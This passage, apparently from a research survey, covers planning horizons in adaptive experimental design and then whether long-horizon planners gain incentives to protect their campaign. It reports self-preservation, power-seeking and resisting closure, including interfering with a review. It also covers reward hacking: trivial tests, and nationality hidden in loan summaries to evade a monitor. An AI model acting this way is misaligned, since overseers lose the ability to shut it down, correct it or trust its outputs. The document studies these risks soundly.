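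Suppose there are many unrelated compounds, each with a 50% chance of being active, and a family of ten related compounds that are either all active, with probability 40%, or all inactive. A greedy experimenter with ten tests never tests the family and finds five active compounds on average. A planner tests one member of the family first. If it is active, the planner tests the other nine and finds ten in total. If not, the planner uses the other nine tests on unrelated compounds and finds 4.5 on average. The planner's expected total is $0.4\times10+0.6\times4.5=6.7$.

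A horizon of 2 is enough to find this plan, because starting with the family already yields 1.1 successes on average over two tests, compared with 1 for the unrelated compounds. If the family has only a 20% chance of being active, starting with it yields an average of $0.6n-0.4$ successes over $n$ tests, compared with $0.5n$ for greedy choice, so it is better only if $n$ is more than 4. In that case, a planner with a horizon of 2 or 3 behaves exactly like a greedy one, while a planner with a horizon of 5 finds an average of 5.6 active compounds in ten tests instead of 5.

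A non-myopic policy for active search, published in 2017 by some of the BINOCULARS researchers, accounts for each possible result of the next test and assumes that the experimenter will then choose all the remaining tests at once. In the example, this finds the best plan. BINOCULARS would not, because its plan can't react to the first result, and the best fixed batch is ten unrelated compounds.

A horizon can also be too short for the planner to account for a budget limit. Guo and colleagues tested this by mapping an unknown function when measurements cost more in some places than in others. With a budget for about ten measurements, a horizon of 4 gave the lowest error, followed by a horizon of 2 and then greedy choice. With a budget for about 20, all three did about equally well. Their explanation is that a planner with a horizon of 4 takes the budget into account only when it is about to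 run out, so for most of the longer campaign it plans as if the budget were unlimited.

This result therefore doesn't show that planning is useless in long campaigns. A planner that looked 20 measurements ahead might have done better, but nobody ran one. Guo and colleagues mention a remedy from earlier work that takes less computation, which is to give the planner a smaller, artificial budget. A simple rule simulates the next few experiments, and their total cost becomes the planner's budget, so that cost limits its choices from the start.

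### Why looking further can make things worse

Each extra step of planning adds errors. Guo and colleagues divide the planner's loss into four parts, caused by ignoring experiments beyond the horizon, using an approximate posterior, estimating the EIG from samples, and failing to find the best plan in the tree.

Only the first part necessarily shrinks as the horizon grows. If $m$ experiments follow the next one and the planner considers $j$ of them, the loss from ignoring the rest is at most $(m-j)R$, where $R$ is the most that one experiment can yield. The loss from the approximate posterior grows at most in proportion to $j\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in predicting one result. Both limits are linear in $j$, so their sum is smallest either with no planning or with planning to the very end. For the best horizon to lie in between, each extra step must bring less benefit than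 the one before. The levelling off in the tests suggests that the benefit does diminish in this way.

Guo and colleagues measured the error in the posterior directly. They followed imagined campaigns with the fast network and with a slow, accurate method, using the same designs, and calculated the distance between the two posteriors. It was 0.42 before any imagined result, 0.53 after two and 0.64 after five. So the errors do build up, but about two thirds of the error after five steps was there at the start, where it affects greedy choice too. The measurement comes from the source search, so it only indirectly supports their explanation for the drop in the survey.

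The survey results may have another cause. Guo and colleagues used one imagined result per design in that task, so the further ahead the planner looked, the more its first question depended on chance.

Searching more thoroughly can make the final result worse, as Guo and colleagues found when they started the optimiser from a larger number of random trees with a horizon of 3. They suggest that with more candidates, the planner is more likely to pick one whose value it has overestimated.

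Suppose one plan is truly 0.5 nats better than all the others, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. With ten plans, the planner picks the best one 34% of the time. With 100 plans, it does so only 8% of the time, because some worse plan nearly always looks better by luck. A longer horizon also makes the planner less likely to pick the best plan if it adds plans faster than it improves the estimates.

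All the tests measured in nats also simulate their results from the model that the planner uses, which is the most favourable case for planning. Hedman and colleagues tested a mismatch by training DAD with one prior for the location of a source and drawing the true locations from another. As the two priors moved apart, DAD's total gain fell to almost zero, while Step-DAD's stayed positive. The test shows that a policy fixed in advance can perform badly when its prior is wrong, but it doesn't show whether greedy choice would do better, because it didn't include a greedy method.

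The tuning and robot tasks are more realistic because their functions come from actual programs and simulations, which no statistical model fits exactly. Planning still helped modestly on these tasks. Jiang and colleagues mention a related study in which the horizon adapted to the expected model error and was most often 2.

### What the extra steps cost

Planning ahead adds little computation in some methods and a prohibitive amount in others. In the survey with a budget, COPEx took 10 seconds with a horizon of 1, 19 with a horizon of 2 and 29 with a horizon of 4. The time rose slowly because each design had only one imagined result, so the tree didn't branch. Training the two networks before the campaign took much longer, about 15 hours, but the greedy version needs them as well.

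BINOCULARS runs only slightly slower than greedy choice. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, methods that simulate future decisions one by one scored similarly to BINOCULARS but took orders of magnitude longer. Step-DAD's retraining clearly improved on DAD with about a minute of extra computing.

A minute of computing matters little if each experiment takes a day in the laboratory, but it is too long for someone waiting for the next survey question. Computing time is therefore a weak argument against planning a few steps ahead when experiments are slow. The time people need to build and check a good model is likely to matter more.

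### When a language model chooses the experiments

In the tasks so far, the experimenter picks numbers from a known range. A language model can propose hypotheses in words and write the code to test them, so the set of possible experiments has no clear limits. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) let such a system test up to 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics.

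The system looks for surprising findings. It queries the language model many times about whether a hypothesis is true, both before each test and after showing the model the result. A hypothesis counts as surprising if the average answer crosses 50%. Experts agreed that about two thirds of these findings were surprising.

Each hypothesis grows out of earlier ones, so together they form a tree. To decide which branch to extend, AutoDiscovery gives each branch $b$ a score:

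$$\text{score}(b)=\frac{\text{surprises in }b}{N_b}+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_b}}$$

$N_b$ is the number of hypotheses tested in the branch, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number tested in the larger branch that contains it, and $C$ sets how strongly the system favours branches it has rarely tried. The greedy version is the same system with $C=0$.

Suppose the parent has 100 tests. One branch has produced 15 surprises in 50 tests, and another has produced 1 surprise in 5 tests. The greedy version extends the first branch because its surprise rate is higher (30% versus 20%). With $C=1$, the full system's scores for the two branches are 0.73 and 1.56, so it extends the second.

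The full system found 5% to 29% more hypotheses that were surprising than the alternatives did, and it came first on 17 of the 21 datasets. The alternatives included two methods without a tree, a search that kept only the eight best candidates at each level, and the greedy version. The methods without a tree did worst, so the advantage over the greedy version was presumably less than 29%. That advantage grew during the campaign, as the greedy version found fewer and fewer surprises while the full system hardly slowed down.

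This is good evidence for exploring, but little evidence about the value of planning. Tree search in a game like chess simulates future moves before choosing one. Agarwal and colleagues left out the simulation because testing a hypothesis on existing data takes few resources and doesn't change what the system can test later, so every node in the tree is a test the system has actually run. The second term of the score rewards uncertainty about a branch without calculating what later tests would find there. In that respect AutoDiscovery resembles Thompson sampling more than DAD, and its results support the view that a better one-step rule can make up for much of what greedy choice misses.

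### When planning is worth it

The evidence for planning is strongest when experiments share a tight budget or when one experiment limits the next. Guo and colleagues' survey provides the strongest support. Huan, Marzouk and Shen's work on travelling sensors also supports planning, though they designed their problems to favour it. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* likewise reports its largest gains when there are few experiments relative to the number of factors being tested. However, its baseline was a fixed design, so the gains include the benefit of reacting to results as well as that of planning ahead.

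In these cases, looking one to three experiments beyond the next one seems to capture most of the benefit. An experimenter with computation to spare should probably improve the posterior and the model first, because differences in inference and training often affected results more than differences in horizon. A longer horizon makes sense when there is a specific reason to expect a benefit that arrives late, as with the family of compounds that had a 20% chance of being active.

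When experiments are independent, cheap and easy to repeat, the case for planning is much weaker. DAD's lead in the source search shows that a trained policy can work better than a particular greedy method, but it is unclear whether planning ahead is the reason. Planning also won the only one of these comparisons that used exact greedy designs, but that comparison covered just two measurements on a line, so it is weak evidence about what happens with thirty.

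A better experiment would compare exact greedy choice with exact planning, using the same exact posterior for both. This is feasible for problems of moderate size. The earlier example, with ten designs and two possible results, has about 30 million histories of up to ten experiments if order is ignored. If the unknown has 1,000 possible values, a single computer could calculate the posterior for each history and solve the full Bellman recursion. It could also calculate the exact total EIG for every horizon from 1 to 10, which would eliminate sampling error and any doubt about the quality of the baseline.

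The researchers should draw the problems at random from several families and fix the choice before seeing results, because many existing test problems were picked to make planning look useful. They could then add one complication at a time. Limiting how far the design can change between experiments would show how much carry-over state adds to the value of planning. Replacing the exact posterior with an approximate one for both methods would show how much inference matters and whether approximation hurts the planner more than the greedy method. Generating the results from a model slightly different from the one the methods assume would show at which horizon planning starts to do harm.

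The most useful number to report would be how many extra experiments greedy choice needs to match the planner, because a laboratory could compare that directly with the effort of planning. If greedy choice needed 11 experiments to match a planned campaign of ten, most laboratories would be better off running the extra one. If it needed 15, as the survey with a budget suggests can happen, planning would be worth considerable effort.

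## Does planning for information create incentives beyond the experiments?

If planning ahead can be worth several extra experiments, so can anything that allows more experiments, such as a bigger budget or a laboratory that stays open. A planner that counts later results may therefore have an *instrumental incentive* to secure these things, which is a reason to do so only because they help achieve its stated objective.

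### Causal influence diagrams

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) find such incentives by drawing the decision problem as a *causal influence diagram*, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities (the quantities the decision-maker tries to maximise), and the rest are facts about the world. No arrow leaves a utility. An arrow into a fact or a utility stands for a direct causal effect, while an arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker sees the node where the arrow starts before choosing.

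The main example is a program that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. The program could get more clicks by stirring up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

To define the incentive, start with a program that already chooses its posts optimally. Now imagine that the user's opinions change as if the program had shown different posts, while the posts themselves stay the same. If this would change the expected number of clicks, the program has an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's opinions. In general, let $X$ be any node, $d$ an alternative decision and $o$ what the decision-maker observes. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some $d$ gives

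$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid o],$$

where $U_{X_d}$ is the utility when $X$ responds to $d$ and everything else responds to the original decision.

We can rule out an incentive from the diagram alone, without calculating these expectations. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility. "Allows" means that the incentive exists for at least some of the numerical relationships the arrows could represent, so the diagram doesn't show how strong it is. This criterion excludes side effects, because no chain leads from them to a utility. It also excludes things that would be useful to control but that the decision can't affect, such as the opinions the user held beforehand.

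### One laboratory, two objectives

Suppose a laboratory can run one experiment this month and another next month. Let $D_1$ be this month's choice, $L_2$ whether the laboratory is open next month, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ the two results, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ the information gained from each. If this month's choice can affect whether the laboratory stays open, the world contains two chains of cause and effect:

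$$D_1\to Y_1\to U_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad D_1\to L_2\to Y_2\to U_2$$

For a greedy chooser, only $U_1$ is a utility. The chain through $L_2$ still exists, but it ends in something the objective doesn't count, so there is no control incentive on the laboratory's survival. For a planner that maximises the information from the whole campaign, $U_2$ is also a utility, and the diagram allows the incentive. The theorem covers a single decision, so next month's choice has to follow a fixed rule here. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning.

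The campaign diagram also contains the chain $D_1\to Y_1\to D_2\to Y_2\to U_2$, in which this month's result helps to choose next month's experiment. This is the purpose of planning, but the chain has the same form as the one through $L_2$. The diagram therefore doesn't show which kind of foresight is welcome, and people have to decide which intermediate nodes they don't want the planner to influence.

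A greedy chooser's indifference also depends on what counts as one experiment. If a single experiment takes six months and the laboratory might close in the third month, $Y_1$ depends on the laboratory surviving after $D_1$ is chosen, so even a greedy chooser has a reason to protect it. $Y_1$ also depends on the measuring instrument, which is why Bengio and colleagues worry about tampering within one experiment.

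### How long a horizon does it take?

A small example puts numbers on the incentive. In each period the planner can run one experiment, which yields one unit of information. After each period there is a 10% chance that the laboratory closes for good. The planner can instead spend one period securing the laboratory, for example by negotiating a long lease. That period yields no information but removes the risk from then on. With $h$ periods left, the most information that the planner can expect is

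$$V(h)=\max\{\,h-1,\;1+0.9\,V(h-1)\,\},\qquad V(0)=0.$$

Securing the laboratory now leaves $h-1$ safe periods, worth one unit each. Experimenting yields one unit immediately and a 90% chance of continuing with $h-1$ periods.

| Periods left | Secure now | Experiment now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.439 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.095 |
| 6 | 5 | 4.686 |
| 7 | 6 | 5.5 |

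The planner experiments if it has five periods or fewer and secures the laboratory if it has six or more. A greedy chooser never secures, because in every period it compares 0 units from securing with 1 from experimenting. Over 30 periods, the greedy chooser gains 9.6 units on average and the planner gains 29. The switching point depends on the risk of closure. Securing gains more from three periods on if the risk is 50% per period, and from 15 periods on if it is 1%.

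If the campaign has no fixed end, the choice depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Securing the laboratory is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and never securing it is worth $1/(1-0.9\gamma)$, so securing it is better only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.76.

So far this is good management, and a human director would probably do the same. But the calculation is identical whether "securing" means buying fire insurance or hiding a bad safety report from the owners. The recursion also counts every closure as a loss, even one that the owners order for a good reason.

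### Remaining uncertainty limits the stake

Gaining one unit of information per experiment for 30 experiments requires a lot of initial uncertainty about a single question. If the unit is a bit, the experimenter would need to start with about a billion equally likely hypotheses. In most campaigns, experiments yield less information as the answer becomes clearer.

Suppose the first experiment yields one unit of information, each later experiment yields half as much as the one before, and the campaign has no time limit. A secured laboratory yields $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$ units in total. If the laboratory is not secured, each experiment has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so the expected total is $1/(1-0.45)=1.82$ units. Securing the laboratory adds only about 0.18 units.

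A campaign can't be expected to yield more information than is still missing. If the unknown is one of a fixed list of possibilities, the missing information is the remaining entropy. With eight equally likely hypotheses, there are at most 3 bits to gain, however long the laboratory stays open. Once one hypothesis reaches 99% probability and the others share the rest equally, only 0.11 bits are left. A planner with a fixed question therefore tends to have less reason to protect its laboratory as it succeeds, although a surprising result can temporarily increase the missing information.

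This limits what the planner would give up to secure the laboratory, but it doesn't make the planner indifferent. Without a penalty for securing it, the planner will do so whether the advantage is 0.18 units or 19. Returns that halve with each experiment even shorten the horizon at which the planner starts to secure the laboratory, from six periods to four, because the experiment it gives up is the last and least valuable one. At four periods, securing the laboratory yields 1.75 units, compared with 1.744 otherwise. The small advantage helps mainly because a small penalty can outweigh it. A penalty of 0.2 units would remove the incentive, whereas no fixed penalty would be enough with constant returns and an unlimited horizon.

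The limit also holds only if the question is fixed and discrete. A continuous quantity always has another decimal place to learn, although progress is slow. In the earlier treatment example, 64 trials yield 1.16 bits and a million would yield about 8. If the planner can add new questions, the stake can grow again each time it adds one.

The limit also doesn't apply to a planner that seeks surprise instead of information. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares two theoretical agents with finite horizons, one that seeks information and one that seeks unpredictable observations. Random noise distracts the second kind of agent and never becomes predictable, so such an agent could have an incentive to keep a laboratory open forever to watch a random number generator.

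### Three conditions

The examples suggest three conditions that a planner has to meet before it has a reason to protect its laboratory for the sake of later experiments:

1. Its planning horizon is above 1.
2. It can affect some state that carries over from one experiment to the next.
3. Its model, or the set of campaigns it trained on, includes that effect.

If any of the three conditions is missing, today's choice is no longer linked to later information. Meeting all three can be harmless, but the incentive becomes harmful when the carry-over state is something people need to control themselves, such as whether the campaign continues.

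| System | Horizon above 1 | State it can affect | Effect in its model | What it has a reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD policy for independent experiments | Yes | None | No | Gather knowledge that helps later |
| Planned moving sensor | Yes | The sensor's position | Yes | Move early to a good position |
| Language-model agent with a laboratory account | Yes, if its task is a whole campaign | Bookings, supplies, perhaps funding | Probably | Possibly keep the laboratory open |

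A DAD network can't extend its campaign and never trains on one that closes early, so its long horizon is harmless here. An engineer could change that by adding random early closures and an option to renew the lease, but both changes would be visible in the code.

Shen and Huan's sensor, which moves toward a corner before the source switches on, meets all three conditions. Its early move reflects a control incentive in a working planner. The incentive is harmless because nobody else needs the sensor to stay in the middle. The number of experiments is fixed, so the planner can't affect when the campaign ends.

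*Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) trains a policy for a similar contaminant search that decides both where to move the sensor and when further movement is no longer worthwhile. Because each experiment carries a penalty, the policy has an incentive to stop as well as to continue. In training, it tended to stop too early unless the early part of training forced it to run longer campaigns.

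The language-model agent is the difficult case. Suppose a company asks it to run a campaign of 30 experiments and gives it an account that can book instruments, order supplies and send emails. It then has many ways to affect later experiments, and nobody has listed them. Its training data presumably included a great deal about how laboratories lose their funding, so its model probably includes the effect of its actions on the campaign's funding, even though no engineer put that there. It is unclear whether the agent maximises the information from the campaign. It may pursue its task less consistently than the recursion assumes, or for reasons other than gaining information.

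### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers many objectives instead of one, and examines which choices are optimal for most of them. The agents move between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The *power* of a state is roughly the average reward an optimal agent can collect from there on, averaged over possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state that also offers a permanent move to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two random rewards.

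Swapping which states earn which rewards produces different versions of a goal. Here, a choice tends to be optimal for "most" goals if, for any goal, it is strictly better than the alternative in at least as many of these versions as it is strictly worse.

Turner and colleagues' results depend on the discount factor. They prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at every factor from 0 to 1, but the proof requires that the possible futures after the choice that keeps more options open contain an exact copy of those after the other choice. They describe this kind of symmetry as hard to satisfy. At a factor of 0, the agent is greedy and the result allows a tie. In that case, if the rewards are random and independent, two choices that lead to different next states are equally likely to be best, however many options lie beyond them.

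Their result about shutdown needs less symmetry, but it covers only agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, without discounting. Suppose an agent can choose which of 100 states to stay in forever, and one of them is being switched off. With random rewards, being switched off is the best choice for only 1% of goals. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with a discount factor close to 1 also tend to seek power. They prove that an action that leads to more power at a factor of 1 still does so at factors close enough to 1, but they don't prove that the action is then usually optimal.

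The theorems are therefore consistent with the laboratory example at both extremes, but they don't give a figure like 0.76 for the point in between. A short horizon also doesn't rule out every kind of power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that greedier policies might tend to accumulate short-term power. For example, a greedy experimenter with no interest in next year's budget might still take over another team's microscope today.

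The theorems also shouldn't be applied directly to an experiment planner because they assume that the agent sees the full state of the world and acts optimally, whereas an experimenter doesn't yet know the answer. Another reason is that they concern most goals, and information gain could be an exception. Turner and colleagues construct a small world in which the choice that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of goals. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that neither these theorems nor a leading informal argument establishes a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking AI poses a significant existential risk.

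This criticism matters less for the laboratory, because anyone who knows the objective and the available actions can calculate the incentive, as in the table above, without assuming anything about goals in general.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider knowledge as a goal in its own right. They imagine ideal agents with a "delusion box" that lets them replace their own observations. An agent that seeks reward uses the box to show itself the maximum reward. If the outside world can also rewrite its code, its only remaining task is to survive so that it can keep using the box. An agent that values what it will know at some distant time avoids constant use of the box, because invented observations teach it nothing about the world. It still tries to survive, since it can't learn without its code intact, but survival alone isn't enough. These are informal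 arguments about agents that no computer could run, but they are consistent with the laboratory example, where staying open is valuable only as long as there is something left to learn.

### What has been tested

No published experiment seems to have given an information-maximising planner a way to protect its own campaign and tested whether a longer planning horizon makes it do so more often.

The closest study is probably *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, without showing them the score. The only reward was the agent's error in predicting what would happen next. Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that a game had ended, so dying was just another event. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they had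 seen many times and could predict well.

This shows that a form of self-preservation can arise from curiosity alone. But prediction error isn't information about a fixed question. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel, the agent took drastically longer to learn to reach the goal. The agents also kept learning after each death, so the experiment didn't test how they would respond to a permanent shutdown. The main comparisons varied how the agents processed the screen, not how far ahead they looked.

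Tests of language-model agents come closer to the laboratory account. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents realistic, low-stakes computer tasks in which breaking an instruction could be useful, for example for self-preservation. They counted such behaviour in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) put frontier models in charge of a simulated computer system and estimated power-seeking rates from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. Their method caught every case when they explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates probably don't come from an insensitive test. They found that resistance to changes of goal was a more pronounced problem. The agents in both studies had ordinary computer tasks, so the results don't show what an information objective would add.

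To test this directly, researchers could start by adding a risk of closure and an option to secure the laboratory to a simulator, then training one policy for each horizon from 1 to 10. With the numbers above, well-trained policies should secure the laboratory only at horizons of 6 or more. Policies trained without closures should have no reason to secure it at any horizon. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration that includes knowledge-seeking agents, might be a convenient simulator for this test.

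For language models, the test could borrow from Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, who varied whether the forbidden action was useful, whether the agent had permission and whether anyone was monitoring it. The agent would run a simulated laboratory due to close after a review, and could disobey instructions by interfering with the review. Some agents would choose only the next experiment, and others would plan a campaign of 30. Interfering would keep the laboratory open in half of each group's runs and make no difference in the rest. If planning for information is the cause, interference should be more common only when the agent has a long campaign and interfering would keep the laboratory open. Distinguishing an interference rate of 10% from one of 5% would take about 430 runs of each version.

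The researchers should also vary how much the agent has left to learn. An agent that protects the laboratory for the sake of information should mostly stop doing so once the question is nearly settled. If it keeps protecting the laboratory at the same rate, it has some other reason, such as imitating what a human scientist would do, and shortening its planning horizon might not help.

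## Does capping the planning horizon work, and what does it cost?

The effect of shortening the planning horizon depends on whether a laboratory caps the horizon used in training, the depth of search before each choice, the number of experiments, or the memory carried from one choice to the next.

### Four kinds of cap

With a capped *training horizon*, training reinforces a choice only for the reward it earns within a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't favor choices that set up later rewards. But the cap doesn't control how the system reasons after training, and it doesn't prevent harmful choices that are rewarded immediately.

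A cap on *search depth* limits how far ahead a planner looks at each decision. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead but keeps acting forever. It never invests in a capability that is useful only after those steps, which makes its actions easier for people to oversee. This protection disappears if the planner adds an estimate of the value of everything that happens after the search ends. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes such an estimate so that a short search still serves long-term goals. In the earlier example of the laboratory that might close, a planner that searches one period ahead and then adds the exact value $V_{n-1}$ secures the lease whenever a full planner would.

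A cap on the *number of experiments* limits how much a campaign can do before someone reviews it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes a legal limit of this kind, set at the longest run of autonomous actions that tests have shown to be safe. The planner can still plan up to the limit, so in the lease example a short campaign removes the incentive to secure the laboratory only if the risk of closure is low. The planner also has to account for the limit, or it may run experiments to prepare for later ones that never happen.

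A cap on *memory* stops a system from passing private notes from one choice to the next. The cap can cover only the notes, because adaptive design would be impossible without the results of earlier experiments. But the choices themselves can still carry a message. With ten designs available, each choice can convey up to 3.3 bits to whatever system makes the next one.

### How MONA replaces foresight with approval

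MONA, short for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, caps the training horizon and has an overseer supply the missing foresight. Farquhar and colleagues developed it at the AI company Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximises the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything afterwards:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[v(s')]\big\}$$

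The term $v(s')$ corresponds to $V_{n-1}$ in the Bellman recursion. MONA drops it and adds approval instead:

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s)=\arg\max_a\big\{r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big\}$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The estimate could come from one person's score, a prediction market, or a whole research project. Training can teach the agent a long strategy, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance.

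Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagrams from the previous section to prove that when a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to control the resulting state, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward. As with the greedy chooser in the laboratory example, this is because later rewards are not utilities in MONA's diagram. An ordinary agent's incentives extend to the end of the task. A MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving.

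In theory, the cap need not reduce performance. If the approval equals the true future value under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the value of letting an expert finish the task, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Any loss therefore comes from errors in the approval. Farquhar and colleagues do not prove that MONA prevents every long-range trick, because an agent can set one up by accident if each step happens to look good.

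### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and another for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't want. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

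In the loan test, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow did so 70% of the time. The ordinary model did better than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost no hints of it. In one case, the model described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

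The decision step had no access to the original application, so this test also shows how a memory cap can fail when training rewards both steps together. The monitor seems to have mattered less than one might expect, because the ordinary model still hid nationality in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it instead of penalising them.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learn to block the camera, while agents trained with MONA don't.

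Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in Camera Dropbox. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of 1 but blocked the camera again at longer horizons. With noisy approval, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to block the camera. However, a developer who doesn't know what unwanted behaviour to look for would have trouble finding those horizons.

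Basing approval on simulated outcomes can restore the incentive that the cap is supposed to remove. In another version of the loan test, a frozen model made the decision from the rewritten text, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. Training still covered only one step at a time, but the trained model learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would infer the nationality.

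### Approval learned from examples

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a formula that encoded the intended behaviour. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and another the probability of cheating, and the difference between the two probabilities served as the approval.

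| Method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary reinforcement learning and ideal approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published contrast but don't independently replicate the training. The result for learned approval is new but hard to interpret, because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most versions only once. An agent that rarely completes the task also has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might raise the 11.9% or bring back the cheating.

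### One-step training and long-range reasoning

A system trained on one-step rewards may still reason about long-term consequences. Richard Ngo raised this objection in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from training. The objection is serious because, in their own theory, the best one-step policy under perfect approval is also the best long-term policy. A system that has learned to imitate the overseer's judgement would then choose the same actions as one that works out long-term consequences itself, so training could not select between them. They might behave differently once the overseer stopped judging their actions.

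Language models are a partial test, because their basic training is to predict one word or word fragment at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model already represented the word "accountant" internally at this point, which led it to continue with "an" instead of "a". Suppressing such representations made the correct "an" less likely. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied similar preparation in rhymes and answers to questions. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on the next word can look further ahead when the task requires it.

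These plans are short. Hanna and Ameisen found that even large Qwen-3 models rarely planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. An earlier study, *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), found that preparation for later words played only a small part in ordinary text, though it mattered more in larger models. These findings don't show that one-step training would produce a system that protects its laboratory for months.

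However, a language-model agent has an easier way to plan, because it can write out a plan for 30 experiments before choosing the first. MONA treats all of that reasoning as part of a single step. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that training on short episodes can also encourage goals that extend beyond the episode if the training is meant to produce long-term optimisation. MONA arguably meets this condition, since its approval rewards actions for their long-term usefulness.

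### Hidden incentives from an outer loop

An outer training process around the one-step process can also bring back long-range incentives. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with a learner that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Its reward depends on its actions in the current and previous rounds.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
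|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and subtracts a full point from the next one. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should therefore always defect, which gives an average reward of −0.5, although always cooperating would give 0. The learner has no memory and receives no observations. Its single parameter sets its probability of defecting.

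On its own, the learner almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, even though the reward and the one-step training rule had not changed. Selection favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

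Even without an outer loop, a learner using Q-learning, another one-step method, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so Q-learning gave its current cooperation some of the credit for its earlier cooperation.

A laboratory could create an outer loop without noticing if it trained many greedy systems to choose experiments and kept those whose campaigns yielded the most information. In the lease example, a system that happened to secure the laboratory at the start would gain about three times as much over 30 periods as one that never did. Selection would therefore strongly favour securing it, even though every system was trained with a horizon of 1.

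Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that its preparations benefit another learner. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without an outer loop, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. A company with several similar laboratories could rotate its experiment-choosing systems in the same way, but each system would need the full history of every laboratory it moved to.

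### Tricks that take only one step

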